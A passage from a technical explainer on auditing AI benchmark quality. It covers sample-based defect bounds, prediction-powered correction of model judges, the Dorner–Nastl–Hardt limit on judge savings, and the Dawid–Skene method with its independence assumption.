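Suppose a person checks n randomly chosen items and finds no defects. If the defect rate is D, the chance of this is (1 − D)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for D gives the highest defect rate still reasonably compatible with the result, which is close to 3/n for large samples. For 300 items, this rate is about 1%, and the check takes 25 hours at five minutes an item.

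The table gives this upper limit, at 95% confidence, for clean samples and for samples in which 2% of the items are defective.

| Items checked | Limit if none are defective | Limit if 2% are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The limit depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the benchmark, so a sample of 300 items is about as informative for a set of 100,000 as for a set of 10,000. Eleven of Xiong's 16 benchmarks had a perfect result for evidence correspondence on 50 items, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

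The sample has to be drawn at random from the finished files. Reviewers will find more defects per hour if they check items flagged by a statistic, but the share of defects among those items is a poor estimate of the share in the whole set. A builder with time to check 400 items could check 300 random ones to estimate the defect rate and 100 flagged ones to repair as many defects as possible.

The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the true defect rate at 2%, not 1%. The two reviewers in the *BenchBench* audit shared one flag out of five, so unless most of their flags were false alarms, each missed defects that the other found.

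### Correcting a judge with human labels

A model judge can assess every item but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines its judgments with those of people, who are more reliable but can assess only a few items, and uses the human sample to measure the judge's bias.

Suppose a judge flags 5% of a benchmark's 10,000 items. People check 300 random items and find 21 defective, or 7%. The judge had flagged 12 of the same 300, or 4%. It therefore reports 3 points too few on the sample, and the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 8%:

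corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate on the checked items)

On average, this gives the rate that people would have found by checking everything, however biased the judge is. But a poor judge adds random error, so a better version gives its verdicts a weight w:

corrected rate = human rate + w × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on the checked items)

With a weight of 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human ones. If the judge flagged 9 of the 21 defective items and 3 sound ones, the best weight is about 0.7 and the estimate becomes 7.7%. The margin of error falls from 2.9 points with human labels alone to 2.4, the same as if people had checked about 420 items instead of 300.

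*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives an upper limit on this gain. Its main case is estimating a tested model's accuracy when people mark a sample of its answers and a judge marks all of them. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, adding the judge's marks to n human labels gives at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone. For random samples and right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased method can exceed this limit unless it also models how the marks depend on the particular question.

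They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it marks.

This example shows why. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three judges each grade 900 of its answers accurately. The judges differ only in which 100 answers they misgrade.

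| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | What 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 300 |
| Accepts 50 wrong answers, rejects 50 right ones | 0.20 | 374 |
| Rejects 100 right answers | 0.44 | 540 |

The judge has to find the model's errors, but it makes mistakes as often as the model does. The judge in the top row agrees with the truth 90% of the time by accepting everything, so it saves no labels.

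High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that is right on 95% of a model's answers can overstate or understate the model's accuracy by up to 5 points, so without correction it can reverse the order of two models less than 10 points apart. Dorner and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a judge's answers serve as the key for yes-or-no questions. If the tested models are right whenever the judge is, any additional correct answer is on a question the judge got wrong and is marked wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

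In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot replies, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models available judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, and rises from two to four if it makes half as many. A judge can make fewer mistakes when checking is much easier than answering, for example when it has the source passage and the tested model does not.

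The same mathematics applies to estimating the share of sound items in a benchmark. If 93% of the items are sound and the evaluator judges no more than 93% of the items correctly, using it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Another correction uses the judge's error rates directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into the estimate itself. In the simplest case, the share of items that a judge flags is:

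flagged share = D × catch rate + (1 − D) × false rejection rate

If the judge flags 10% of items, catches 70% of the defective ones and rejects 5% of the sound ones, the defect rate is 7.7%. But if it rejects 8% of the sound ones, the defect rate is only 3.2%. A builder therefore needs a good estimate of the false rejection rate, which again requires human labels.

Some corrections use no human labels, such as adjusting a judge's scores for text length. This adjustment can do harm because longer texts are sometimes better. On a collection of machine-written summaries, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between length and human quality scores, and correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality. It would not have been possible to tell which case applied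 from the judge's scores alone.

### Can agreement between models reveal their error rates?

Estimating error rates without human labels would cost even less. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate error rates for clinicians who assess the same patients when nobody knows the right assessments. Their method infers each clinician's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them.

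Verdicts from two judges cannot determine the defect rate and the judges' accuracy without further assumptions. There are five unknowns: the defect rate, and each judge's catch rate and false rejection rate. The verdicts supply only three independent numbers, which are how often both judges flag an item, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Three judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

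The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's among sound items, and likewise among defective items. It also assumes that the judges are better than chance, because without that assumption the data fit equally well with every verdict reversed.

For example, suppose three judges are equally accurate, with the same accuracy a on sound and defective items. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

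agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If each pair agrees on 82% of items, a is 90%.

Now suppose all three judges make the same mistake on 10% of items, and on the rest each is right eight times in nine, independently of the others. As before, each pair agrees on about 82% of items and all three agree on about 73%, but each judge is right on only 80%. A builder relying on the Dawid–Skene assumption would conclude that the judges make half as many mistakes as they do.

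Models violate the assumption of independent errors in practice, since they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would explain. More elaborate methods allow for some dependence between judges, and with more judges a builder can detect errors that only some of them share. But if every judge passes a defective item, its verdicts are identical to those of a sound item that every judge passes, so no calculation on the verdicts alone can separate the two.

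A few human labels can help distinguish independent errors from shared ones. In the example with independent errors, all three judges are wrong on about one in 700 of the items they agree on. With shared errors, they are wrong on about one in seven. If a person checks 20 random items that the judges agree on, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 3% if the errors are independent and 95% if they are shared.
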